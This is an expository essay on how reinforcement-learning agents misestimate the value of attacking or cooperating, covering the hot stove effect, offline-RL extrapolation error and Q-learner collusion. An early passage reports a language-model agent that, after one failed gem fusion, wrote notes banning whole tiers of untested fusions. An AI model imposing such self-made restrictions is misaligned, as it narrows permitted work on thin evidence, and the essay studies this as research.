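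The hot stove effect is a natural explanation for why these agents avoid blocks, but their low estimate of picking one up may have been accurate at first. A beginner that cannot tell good blocks from bad ones loses on average by picking one up. The estimate may become too low later, when the agent could have learned the difference but has stopped picking up blocks.

Language models can overgeneralise from one failure when they write notes for themselves. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent using the model Opus 5 in a game about combining gems. The agent had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. In its notes for a later round, it banned all second- and third-tier fusions, most of which it had never tested. Its score rose from 46 to 81 and then stayed at 83. This single run doesn't establish that the ban held the score down, but a written ban could similarly stop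 an agent from retrying an attack that failed the first time through bad luck.

The most direct evidence about aggression comes from animals. In *Pre-adult aggression and its long-term behavioural consequences in crickets*, first fights between adult males typically reached level 4 on a scale of escalation. The typical level was 0 when two previous losers met and 5.5 when two previous winners met. The losers' behaviour fits the hot stove effect, although a loser may also have learned something true about its own strength.

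The winners are harder to reconcile with self-correction. In *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, Perkes and Laskowski (2025) simulated animals that revise their estimate of their own size after every contest. An animal that expects to win puts in more effort, which makes it more likely to win, so its next fight may confirm an overestimate instead of correcting it. The trade-or-attack example leaves this out because the true value of a raid there doesn't depend on what the agent expects.

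### When cooperation is the action that agents abandon

The hot stove effect makes an action with erratic rewards look worse than it is, and in some games that action is cooperation. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting hare always yields 3, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise. If the partner joins in 90% of the time, hunting stag yields 3.6 on average, so the agent should cooperate.

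An agent that hunts stag only while its average payoff from stag exceeds 3 will stop after any failure in the first four hunts, because even three successes and one failure average exactly 3. The chance of such a failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. So at least a third of these agents abandon a reliable partner, and without exploration they never find out that they were wrong.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a research summary, gives the same explanation for why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly distrusts a person avoids them, and so never sees evidence that they can be trusted. Learning from one's own choices can therefore make an agent less cooperative because it undervalues peace, rather than because it overvalues attack.

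### What it costs to correct an overestimate

One reply to the hot stove objection is that an agent can correct its overestimate of an attack only by attacking. In the trade-or-attack example, an agent that raids only while raids look better than trade will eventually stop, because the average of enough raids approaches 0. With no limit on raids, it makes nearly five on average before giving up. Since each raid is worth 1 less than a day's trade, the agent loses about five days' worth of trade learning this. Some agents take much longer, and about 6% are still raiding after 16 raids. The five-day figure also excludes the neighbour's losses, which could be much larger.

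Without exploration, the same rule is much worse at finding attacks that are worth making. Suppose a raid brings +8 or −4 with equal chance, so attack is worth 2 on average, while trade is still worth 1. Half the agents lose their first raid and never try again, and roughly 80% eventually give up. If they all had to make nine raids before choosing, 75% would correctly prefer attack.

Exploration would eventually correct these agents' estimates, but only if each agent keeps raiding; a high average number of trials across agents is not enough. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) describes a learner that abandons an option permanently if its first payoff is extreme and otherwise uses it forever. The average number of trials grows without limit, yet a fixed share of learners keep an estimate based on one extreme payoff.

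Denrell and March point out that protecting a learner from rejecting good options too early also makes it persist longer with bad ones. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Penalties for early failures can discourage an agent from exploring, and one remedy is to reset the agent during training. When the researchers reset a DQN agent, it failed significantly more often while learning.

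An agent that starts a war it cannot end may learn that it was wrong, but it may be unable to correct the mistake because it never faces the same choice again. How likely it is to make the mistake depends on how it decides. Suppose it judges war from other evidence, such as its neighbours' wars, and each case is as noisy as a raid in the table. If it waits for nine cases before deciding, it attacks by mistake 25% of the time. If it reconsiders after every case and attacks the first time war looks better than trade, it attacks within nine cases 71% of the time, and expects to gain 4.7 on average from a war worth nothing.

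The second agent has seen no more evidence than the first, and usually less, but it attacks more often because it has up to nine chances to be misled and being misled once is enough. An irreversible attack therefore acts like training that stops on a good result. The hot stove effect does not protect the agent here, because the agent keeps receiving evidence about war while it remains at peace, so a low estimate can recover until it attacks.

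A simulator can restore an agent's ability to correct its estimates if the agent can start a war, see how it ends, and begin again. The corrected estimates are only as accurate as the simulation. An agent that learns entirely from stored records cannot test its estimates at all (*Learning from fixed data, where mistaken estimates go uncorrected*).

### When overestimating an erratic option helps

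An overestimate can be useful because it leads an agent to investigate. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested this with a version of the two-state example in which going left leads to eight actions. Each action's reward is an average, μ, plus random noise between −1 and +1. They set μ to +0.1 in one test, which made left better, and to −0.1 in the other, which made right better.

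"Maxmin Q-learning: Controlling the Estimation Bias of Q-learning" compares Q-learning and Double Q-learning with a method that keeps several estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and uses the highest of these in the target. Keeping more estimates lowers the target. For eight equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −τ and +τ, the paper's formula gives a bias of 0.78τ with one estimate, 0.40τ with two and −0.06τ with four, before discounting.

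When the erratic state was good, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while underestimation led Double Q-learning to settle on a worse one, as the hot stove effect would predict. When the erratic state was bad, overestimation delayed learning, but all the methods eventually found the best policy, with Double Q-learning the fastest.

If going left represents starting a war with many possible tactics, Q-learning's optimism would lead an agent to fight bad wars until it learned to avoid them, and to discover profitable ones sooner. The agents in this experiment could tolerate such mistakes because they could replay the game as often as they needed, and going left lost them a tenth of a point on average.

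## Learning from fixed data, where mistaken estimates go uncorrected

An agent that is still collecting data can try an attack it has overrated and correct its estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed record can't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as learning from existing data, with no further trials until training is over. This approach appeals to developers in fields such as medicine and driving, where a half-trained agent's experiments could hurt someone.

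Fixed data preserve the errors described so far. If an agent inherits another trader's record of 100 trades and nine raids, going over the same raids again doesn't change their average payoff, so any overestimate or underestimate of the value of raiding remains. If that trader raided only while raids looked profitable, the record also reflects the hot stove effect.

Fixed data also allow a different error, which arises when the agent has to value an action that the record doesn't contain.

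### Rarely recorded and unsupported actions

The standard error, σ/√n, is large for a rarely recorded action and undefined for one that was never recorded. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table, an action missing from the data keeps its starting value, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. For example, if trading is worth 1 and the data contain no attacks, the agent will always trade if its estimate for attacking started at 0, and always attack if it started at 5.

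A neural network produces a value for any action in any situation, using weights fitted to other cases. An unsupported action has few or no examples in the situation at hand, so its estimate is mostly a guess. The errors in such guesses need not average out to zero, and more data about other actions may not reduce them. This can happen even when payoffs aren't erratic, as in the deterministic Atari games, so only the rarity in premise 3 matters here.

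Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error. One of their examples has two situations, which can stand for a weak and an alert neighbour, and two actions, which can stand for attacking and waiting. Attacking the weak neighbour earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The record contains one attack on the weak neighbour and one day of waiting while the neighbour was alert, and each was the best choice. Suppose a learner values an unrecorded case by the nearest recorded case of the same action. Because it has only one example of each action, with γ = 0.9 it values attacking at about 5.3 and waiting at about 4.7 in both situations. It therefore attacks the alert neighbour too, although every entry in its record is accurate.

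In practice, there is no sharp distinction between rare and unsupported actions. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) note in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that neural networks also tend to fit rare examples poorly. Three raids among 10,000 trades have little influence on the total error that training minimizes.

### How a wrong guess spreads

Gulcehre and colleagues use an example with one recorded action and two unrecorded ones to illustrate the problem. Suppose an army at the border can trade, lay siege or set an ambush, but the recorded data include only trade.

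1. Trade is worth 1, and the network estimates it correctly. Siege and ambush are both worth 0, but the network guesses +3 for siege and −3 for ambush.
2. The two errors cancel on average, but the maximum picks out the siege. The highest estimate at the border is 3, when the best true value is 1.
3. Moving the army to the border brings no reward. With γ = 0.9, its target is 2.7 instead of 0.9.
4. When the network raises its estimate for moving the army, it also raises its estimates for cases that it treats as similar. If these include the siege, the next target will be higher still.

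A simple model shows how this loop can inflate estimates. Suppose an agent faces the same choice every day, trade always earns 1, and γ is 0.9, so trading forever is worth 10. The record contains only trade, and the network's estimate for attack is always c times its current estimate for trade. If c is greater than 1, each round of updates replaces the estimate for trade with 1 plus 0.9c times the old estimate.

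| Attack's guessed value, relative to trade's estimate (c) | Final estimate for trade (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 18 |
| 1.10 | 100 |
| 1.20 | Grows without limit |

The agent prefers attack throughout the last three rows. The payoffs have no noise, and another million days of trade would not change that preference. An active learner usually corrects this kind of mistake by trying a few attacks, which give the network real data to fit. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that ordinary neural-network training can diverge through a loop of this sort.

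### Experiments with simulated robots

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the problem in 2019 with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an actor-critic agent called DDPG on three kinds of record, without letting it control the robot during training:

- **Final buffer.** The record held all one million steps of another DDPG agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied.
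- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for one million steps on exactly the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- **Imitation.** The record held one million steps by an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three tests, the agent without control did much worse than the one that supplied the data. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the imitation test, it quickly began to prefer actions that the expert never took and failed to learn.

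The concurrent test is the most informative because poor data cannot explain its result. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same experience, yet their performance differed widely in every trial. The agent in control could try the actions it overrated, and the results entered the shared data. The other agent overrated different actions, which neither agent tried.

The researchers then built a learner, BCQ, that considers only actions resembling those in the data. In every test, it matched or beat the agent that had supplied the data. When they let it choose actions less like the expert's, its performance fell and its value estimates became less stable.

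More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which an agent learned offline to make a simulated robot run. Its performance improved, then collapsed as training continued, and larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured how far the highest-valued actions lie from the data. The researchers trained networks on four records of simulated robots, then searched for the action with the highest value under each network. The table shows the average size of these actions as a share of the maximum allowed.

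| Record | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The highest-valued actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. The targets in this experiment used only actions from the record, so the loop described above cannot be the cause. The researchers attribute the pattern to the way common networks extend their estimates in a straight line beyond the data. If estimates are rising where the data end, they keep rising up to the limit. Layer normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising networks, barely changed the result.

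This matters for escalation because force often comes in degrees. Suppose an agent can use any level of force x from 0 to 10, and the true value is x − 0.1x², which peaks at 2.5 when x is 5. The data contain only levels from 0 to 3, where more force always did better. If a network fits these data and continues in a straight line beyond them, its estimate for maximum force is 4.9, so the agent chooses maximum force even though its true value is 0.

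The same network would make the opposite mistake if the record contained only heavy fighting, at levels from 7 to 10. Less force would always have done better in that record, so the straight line would give using no force a value of 4.9, although it is also worth 0.

### A log with three attacks

Real records rarely contain attacks made at random times. Suppose a kingdom's log contains 10,000 days of trade and three attacks, all made when the neighbour was weak. The neighbour is weak on one day in five. An attack is worth 4 on those days and −1 on other days, so an attack on a random day is worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Trade is always worth 1, and the payoff spreads are 6 for attack and 1 for trade, as before. An agent that learns from this log can make three errors.

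The estimated value of attacking a weak neighbour rests on three cases, so its standard error is 6/√3, or about 3.5. For trade, the standard error is 0.01. The estimate for attack is right on average, and attacking is the better choice when the neighbour is weak, but noise makes the agent miss a good attack in about 19% of runs.

If the log includes the neighbour's strength, the agent can tell that today's neighbour is strong, but it must extrapolate the value of attacking because the log contains no attacks on strong neighbours. A network might assign attack the same value whatever the neighbour's strength. Its estimate would then average 4 when the true value is −1, and the agent would attack strong neighbours in about 81% of runs. A different network's estimate might be far too low, since the log has no data to correct either error.

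*Selection.* Suppose instead that the log leaves out the neighbour's strength, which the old commander knew from scouts. Every day then looks the same to the agent. Attacking on such a day is worth 0, but the attacks in the log were worth 4 on average because the commander chose the right days. The agent again prefers attack in 81% of runs. The log contains attacks in situations the agent can't distinguish from its own, so it isn't extrapolating this time.

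The errors respond differently to more data. Suppose the commander had made 300 attacks, all on weak days.

| Error | Size with 3 attacks | Size with 300 attacks | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | About 3.5 either way | About 0.35 either way | More attacks on weak neighbours |
| Extrapolation, if the log includes strength | +5 for attacking the strong | +5 | Some attacks on strong neighbours |
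| Selection, if the log omits strength | +4 for attacking on any day | +4 | A record of strength, or attacks on random days |

With 300 attacks in the log, the agent attacks strong neighbours in almost every run, whether or not the log includes their strength. The extra data remove the noise that had sometimes kept it from attacking.

The selection error comes from what statisticians call unmeasured confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the choice of action and its result. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of drivers who brake because of bad road conditions that the data omit. The same conditions cause accidents, so braking can look more dangerous than it is. Attacks can also look worse than they are. If a ruler attacked only when the neighbour was about to invade, attacks in the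 log would coincide with losses that would have happened anyway.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that standard methods assume there are no such hidden factors and can produce harmful policies when they exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one response, which is to assume a limit on how much hidden factors could matter and calculate a range of possible values. If hidden factors could have raised the average payoff of the 300 attacks by at most 4, attack is worth between about 0 and 4, and an agent that goes by the lower figure keeps trading. But the limit has to come from outside the log. If the developers had set it at 2, the lower figure would be about 2 and the agent would attack.

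### Lowering the values of poorly supported actions

The usual remedies keep the agent close to its data. *SMAC* (2026) lists three: training the agent to act much as the data shows, restricting which actions can enter the target, and lowering the values of unfamiliar actions. CQL, the best-known method of the third kind, adds a training penalty that lowers the estimates of unfamiliar actions the agent favours. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) instead uses the lower of two networks' estimates, like the two-critic remedy mentioned earlier, and steers the agent towards nearby actions for which that estimate is higher.

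Suppose an agent learning from the log with three attacks applies such a penalty, subtracting one standard error from each estimate and never taking an action that has no record in the current situation. If the log includes the neighbour's strength, the agent never attacks a strong neighbour, so the extrapolation error does no harm. But it attacks a weak neighbour, which is the right choice, in only 45% of runs instead of 81%.

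If the log omits strength, the penalty also cuts mistaken attacks from 81% of runs to 45%. But the penalty shrinks as the log includes more attacks, even when the estimate measures the wrong quantity. With 300 attacks, the penalty is only about 0.35 while the selection error is still 4, so the agent attacks nearly every time.

These penalties favour actions that are common in the data, whether peaceful or aggressive, so an agent trained cautiously on a record full of fighting will tend to keep fighting. Suppose a log from a long war contains 10,000 attacks and three peace offers, and that a peace offer is worth 4 while another attack is worth 1. With the same payoff spreads as before, the calculation is the same with the labels swapped. The agent offers peace in 81% of runs without the penalty and in only 45% with it.

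Gulcehre and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method, which ranks recorded actions above unrecorded ones. It can favour frequent actions over better but rarer ones, so they give more weight to the parts of the record that turned out well. In the war log, this would help if the peace offers had visibly succeeded.

The result also depends on whether the agent must choose actions in similar proportions to the record or may choose freely among the actions in it. Levine and colleagues describe a learner that has to reach a goal along a line, using a record in which most moves go the wrong way. The learner misses the best route if it must roughly match the record's proportions, but finds it if it may use any action with reasonable support in the record. By the same logic, an agent with the war log could choose peace every time under the second rule, if it counts three offers as enough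 support.

Forbidding all extrapolation also has a drawback. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which limited, properly controlled extrapolation improved learning.

### Frozen policies and active learners

An agent that learned by trial and error is in a similar position once its developers stop training it. It may meet a neighbour unlike any it has seen, and it can no longer learn from the result. One mistake can also lead it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. Levine and colleagues cite a result that if an agent trained on examples of correct decisions errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the best upper bound on its mistakes over H decisions grows with H²ε. If it can also learn the correct decisions for situations that its own behaviour leads to, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, these terms are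 10 and 0.1.

Extrapolation error can occur even when agents collect new data as they learn. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained such agents to control a simulated four-legged robot, but gave the value network a much more detailed description of each action. Across ten runs, performance generally improved, but it sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops coincided with jumps in the estimated values. They limited the next-state value in each target to the range of estimates for recorded actions, which kept the estimates steady until new experience could correct them.

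An agent can also update too many times on the data it has before it collects more. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, gave an agent 1,000 steps of random experience and updated it between 25,000 and 100,000 times before letting it continue. Its value estimates became extremely high, even for actions in the data. The more updates it received, the longer it tended to take to start learning properly. Keeping the agent close to the recorded actions made this growth in value estimates much smaller, which suggests that actions poorly covered by the data triggered it. Some growth remained, and Hussing and colleagues think the training algorithm's momentum, its tendency to keep moving estimates in the same direction, amplified the error. They saw similar jumps in ordinary training with 32 updates per new step.

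In some systems, a planner that looks several steps ahead chooses the actions during training, while the agent also learns a simpler policy. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that the planner may never visit the situations that this policy overrates, so the data the agent keeps collecting doesn't correct the error. If the policy favours an attack that the planner always rejects, the agent never attacks, but the attack's inflated value can still enter the targets for the actions that lead up to it.

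## What happens when Q-learners play each other

So far the neighbour's behaviour has been fixed. If the neighbour also learns, the true value of a raid changes, and an agent that seldom raids is slow to update its estimate.

Suppose a neighbour has no defences, so a raid is worth 4, while a day's trade is worth 5. The agent trades, but exploration makes it raid on about one day in twenty. Then the neighbour builds a wall, which lowers the value of a raid to −2. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate for raiding still averages about 1.6 after 100 days, because it has raided only about five times since. If a bad harvest then makes trade worth nothing, the agent learns this within two weeks, because it trades nearly every day, and it switches to raiding, which it still values at about 1.4 instead of −2.

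This error can arise without noise or a maximum. Each raid's reward could have exactly matched what raids were worth that day, and the estimates here include no later values. A large sample doesn't help. If the agent had raided 100 times before the wall went up and kept a plain average, five raids against the wall would lower its estimate only from 4 to 3.7. Old trials can keep an estimate wrong, contrary to Premise 2's assumption that every extra trial improves accuracy.

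An out-of-date estimate of an action's value reflects how the opponent behaved when the agent gathered most of its experience of that action. This makes raiding look too good in the wall example, but in the best-studied case of two learners it makes cooperation look too good.

### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analyse two Q-learners that play the same game repeatedly and remember nothing of earlier rounds except through their estimates. Each player has $2 and either puts it into a shared pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Paying in is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. With g = 1.8, a player's payoffs are:

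| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 3.8 | 2 |

Defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating, yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Greed and fear are both 0.2 in this game, so by the rule given earlier the two moves have equally variable payoffs, and a difference in spread can't explain anything that goes wrong.

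In the simulations, the learners moved at random 10% of the time, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. They started with estimates higher than anything the game could pay. When g was low they learned to defect. When it was high they mostly cooperated, with short bursts of mutual defection, in a cycle that runs as follows:

1. Both players prefer to cooperate. Each still defects by chance in about one round in twenty and usually earns 3.8, so its estimate for defection slowly rises.
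2. One player's estimate for defection overtakes its estimate for cooperation, and it begins to defect. The other now earns 1.8 by cooperating, and soon defects as well.
3. Both earn 2 by defecting. Their estimates for defection fall quickly, because they update them in nearly every round. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays close to the value it had when both cooperated.
4. Cooperation looks better again, and both players return to it at almost the same time. Neither has spent long enough cooperating with a defector to learn how badly that pays.

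Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. No player is rewarding or punishing the other, since neither can recall what the other did.

The errors are easiest to see when γ is 0 and each estimate tracks the payoff of a single round. Setting γ to 0 does not change how much the learners cooperate. If updates are very small and frequent, and the players start with identical estimates, the cycle shrinks to a point where both actions have the same estimated value. With g = 1.8 and 10% exploration, the formulas give a value of about 3.51 for both actions, and the players prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. The true values below are the average payoffs against the other player's current behaviour.

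| | Both prefer to cooperate (99% of the time) | Both prefer to defect (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| True value of cooperating | 3.51 | 1.89 |
| True value of defecting | 3.71 | 2.09 |
| Estimate for either action | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Error for cooperating | 0.00 | +1.62 |
| Error for defecting | −0.20 | +1.42 |

When both players defect, they overestimate both actions, but cooperation by more. When both cooperate, they rarely try defection and underestimate it. In both phases, the estimated difference between the actions is off by 0.2 in favour of cooperation, which is exactly enough to cancel the advantage of defecting.

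The reason is that a player defects disproportionately often when the other defects too. During cooperation, it updates its estimate for defection in one round in twenty, and each update raises the estimate by an average of 5% of 0.20, or 0.01. During mutual defection, it updates that estimate in nineteen rounds out of twenty, and each update lowers it by an average of 5% of 1.42, or 0.07. One round of mutual defection therefore cancels about 135 rounds of cooperation, which is why the players cooperate so much. As a result, about an eighth of all defections happen in the 1% of rounds when defection has its lowest payoff.

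So rarity distorts an estimate in this game, as expected from premise 3, but the distortion works against the aggressive action.

### Exploration and learning speed

More exploration weakens the effect, because it keeps the estimate for the less favoured action up to date. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for players with identical starting estimates, the cooperative outcome exists only when the exploration rate is below

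1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This threshold is about 67% for g = 1.8, far above the rates researchers normally use, but only about 18% for g = 1.2. Above the threshold, the players always end up defecting. Below it, the result depends on their initial estimates, some of which still lead to permanent defection.

Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated the same game without requiring the players to start alike. With g = 1.7 and 10% exploration, the runs fell into two groups. In one, the estimates stayed high and the players cycled, and in the other, the estimates were low and the players defected. As in the account above, both estimates rose during cooperation, with defection's tending to rise faster, and both tended to fall during defection. Conjeaud detected no cycles when g was below 1.4, although the theory allows them there, and suggests the detection method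 might be responsible. Cooperation of this kind seems to need a game in which defecting gains little.

Cooperation also requires players to explore at similar rates. In Conjeaud's simulations, the player that explored more learned sooner that defecting pays, and it exploited the other until the other learned this too. Here a player becomes more aggressive because it has corrected an underestimate of the value of defecting. If one player explores and the other never does, both end up defecting. A long enough run of defections lowers the non-explorer's estimate for cooperation below the value of defecting forever, and it never cooperates again. Conjeaud also describes two results from 2024 in which exploration gradually fades to nothing. Under the usual exploration rule, only mutual defection is stable in the long run.

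The cleanest test of the explanation is to make the player learn about both actions at the same speed. Suppose that after each round the player works out what the other action would have earned and updates both estimates. Defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating, and any value carried over from the next round is the same for both actions. The gap between the two estimates therefore moves 5% closer to 0.2 each round, whatever the opponent does, and the estimate for defecting eventually stays higher. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that players who learn about all actions at the same speed learn the dominant strategy, the action that is best whatever the others do, provided the others keep trying every action.

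In one example, two firms each charge either $0.50 or $2. If both charge $2, each earns 1. If both charge $0.50, each earns 0.625. If only one charges $0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Firms that learn only from the price they charged can settle on $2, while firms that also work out what the price they didn't charge would have earned end up at $0.50.

Equal learning speeds thus remove an estimation error but make the players more aggressive. In the $2 game, ignoring exploration, each player earns 2 a round instead of 3.6. A developer who corrected out-of-date estimates to prevent needless conflict would cause more of it here.

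### Learners that cannot leave a conflict

Cooperation in these simulations began with high estimates. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, started two learners in mutual distrust instead. Mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 2.5 and being exploited −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds at any tested exploration rate from 2.5% to 20%. With a learning rate of 0.5 and 10% exploration, 92% of pairs escaped at some point, but mutual defection still occurred in 73% of rounds.

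Against an opponent that defects 95% of the time, defecting earns about 1.08 a round and cooperating about −0.38, so a player in this trap that occasionally tries cooperation correctly learns that it earns less. Its estimates don't capture that the opponent would come to cooperate too if both changed course together. Defection looks too good only in comparison with mutual cooperation, which neither player can bring about alone. This happens even though defection is by far the better-tested action.

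Compte then let each player choose a fixed bonus before play began. The player added this bonus to its estimate for cooperation whenever it compared the two actions. The table shows the results for a learning rate of 0.5.

| Bonus of player 1 / player 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Payoff of player 1 / player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 16% | 73% | 1.16 / 1.16 |
| 0.04 / 0 | 50% | 35% | 1.45 / 1.56 |
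| 0.04 / 0.04 | 74% | 12% | 1.74 / 1.74 |
| 0.08 / 0 | 19% | 26% | 0.50 / 1.89 |

A modest bonus benefits a player even if the other player has none. If both use 0.04, or both use 0.06, neither gains by switching to any other bonus tested. The payoffs may explain why the useful range is so narrow. Compte scales rewards by 1 − γ, or 0.05, so the true gap in favour of defecting is about 0.03 against an opponent that mostly cooperates and about 0.07 against one that mostly defects. A bonus between these two values makes a player return cooperation without tolerating constant defection. A bonus of 0.08 makes the player cooperate with any opponent, and the opponent learns to exploit this.

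The bonus works because it changes what the *opponent* learns, not because it corrects an overestimate. The agent's estimate for defection wasn't too high as a forecast of what defecting earns against the current opponent, but it didn't account for changes in what the opponent learns.

A further test added noise to the payoffs. Each player received either 0 or 5 at random, less a cost for cooperating, and cooperation raised the chance of the 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 5% exploration, both players defected in 39% of rounds when they shared their luck and in 82% when each had its own. Noisy payoffs can therefore prolong conflict between learners, but the mechanism differs from the one in the argument about attacks. A run of bad luck while defecting lowers a player's estimate for defection and leads it to try cooperating again. Players who have the bad luck together return to cooperation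 together, but a player who returns alone meets a defector and goes back to defecting.

### Learners that remember the last round

A player that can base its move on the previous round can learn to answer defection with defection, so its estimates depend on what happened in that round. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) proves that such learners can move from constant defection to cooperation. The proof covers self-play, in which both players share one table of estimates.

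For the game above with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, defecting forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5 and cooperating forever is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. Without exploration, the players learn in three phases:

- **Defection loses its lead.** After each mutual defection both defect again, so they update only that estimate, which falls towards 5. The estimate for cooperating after a mutual defection stays at its starting value. If that value is above 5, it eventually comes out on top.
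- **The players alternate.** They now cooperate after a mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5, the value of alternating in this way.
- **Cooperation becomes permanent.** If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 6.5 (and below 9), it is now the higher one. The players keep cooperating, and this estimate rises to 9.

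The players end up cooperating if both made the same move last time and defecting otherwise, a rule known as Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift.

The proof depends on the players initially overestimating the peaceful action, cooperation. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating once after a mutual defection is worth only 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, so a starting value above 5 for cooperation is too high. The players may also overestimate defection at first, but they correct that error because they keep defecting. Their estimate of cooperation stays high until they try it, and then turns out to be justified because the opponent is a copy that switches at the same moment. If the starting value for cooperation is below 5, the players defect forever.

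With a little exploration, the players still reach cooperation with high probability if the learning rate is small enough. At 20% exploration, none of the simulated runs reached it. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network, first against a random opponent and then against itself, and it too went from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. They say the proof's main limitation is that it assumes self-play. Two separate learners can make different moves and so learn different values, although earlier simulations by other researchers suggest that such pairs still cooperate most of the time.

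Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, drop the shared table and let both players explore and learn indefinitely. The players then never stop switching between constant defection, win-stay-lose-shift and other patterns, so the question is how much time they spend in each.

The researchers reason that a pattern ends when random errors reverse the order of two estimates, and that this is most likely in the situation where the true values are closest. They therefore compare the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under constant defection. With T, R, P and S for the payoffs as before, and ε for the exploration rate, cooperation should dominate when the discount factor exceeds

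2(T − R + P − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

The numerator is twice the sum of greed and fear. For the $2 game with 10% exploration, the threshold is about 0.31 when g is 1.8 and about 0.85 when g is 1.6. When g is 1.4, the threshold exceeds 1, so no discount factor is high enough.

The condition is a heuristic because it ignores differences in how noisy the estimates are. Meylahn and Schäfer checked it against simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. The condition scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of classification accuracy where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

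Of these results, this one comes closest to the original argument, because a chance overestimate of defection can end a peace. But chance errors in the other direction can also end a conflict. With g = 1.8, 10% exploration and a discount factor of 0.6, the smallest gap protecting cooperation is 0.57 and the smallest protecting defection is 0.20, both in units of a single round's payoff. Ending the peace therefore takes an error nearly three times as large as ending the conflict does. With a lower g or a lower discount factor, defection is the better protected of the two. So we can't tell which pattern will last longer just from knowing that the estimate for defection is noisy.

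### Overestimation in larger multi-agent systems

The games above are small enough to follow each action's estimate. In larger systems, researchers have mostly asked whether values are too high overall. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann, Gabler and colleagues, 2019), an early example, studies an actor-critic method in which each agent's critic receives every agent's current actions during training.

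One study of a cooperative navigation task took situations and actions from the agents' stored experience, played them out, and compared the rewards with the critics' estimates. The estimates tended to be too high, especially early in training. Not every run had this overestimation, but those that did finished with significantly worse performance. Giving each agent two critics and using the lower value, the remedy described earlier for single agents, turned the overestimate into an underestimate and raised the true rewards.

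Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, argue that the problem grows with the size of a team. If each of N agents has |A| actions, the team has |A|^N joint actions to choose from. For independent normal errors with standard error σ, they prove that

maximization bias ≤ σ√(2N ln |A|)

This is the ceiling given earlier for K options, with K = |A|^N, so it grows with the square root of the number of agents. With ten actions per agent, it is about 2.1σ for one agent, 4.3σ for four and 6.4σ for nine.

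Ackermann and colleagues compared different numbers of agents and found no significant difference in relative overestimation. This is compatible with an upper bound that rises with the number of agents, because the actual bias can stay well below the bound. The assumption that errors are independent across joint actions is also doubtful for the methods that Li and colleagues study. Those methods build a team's value from one estimate per agent, so two joint actions that differ in a single agent's move share most of their errors.

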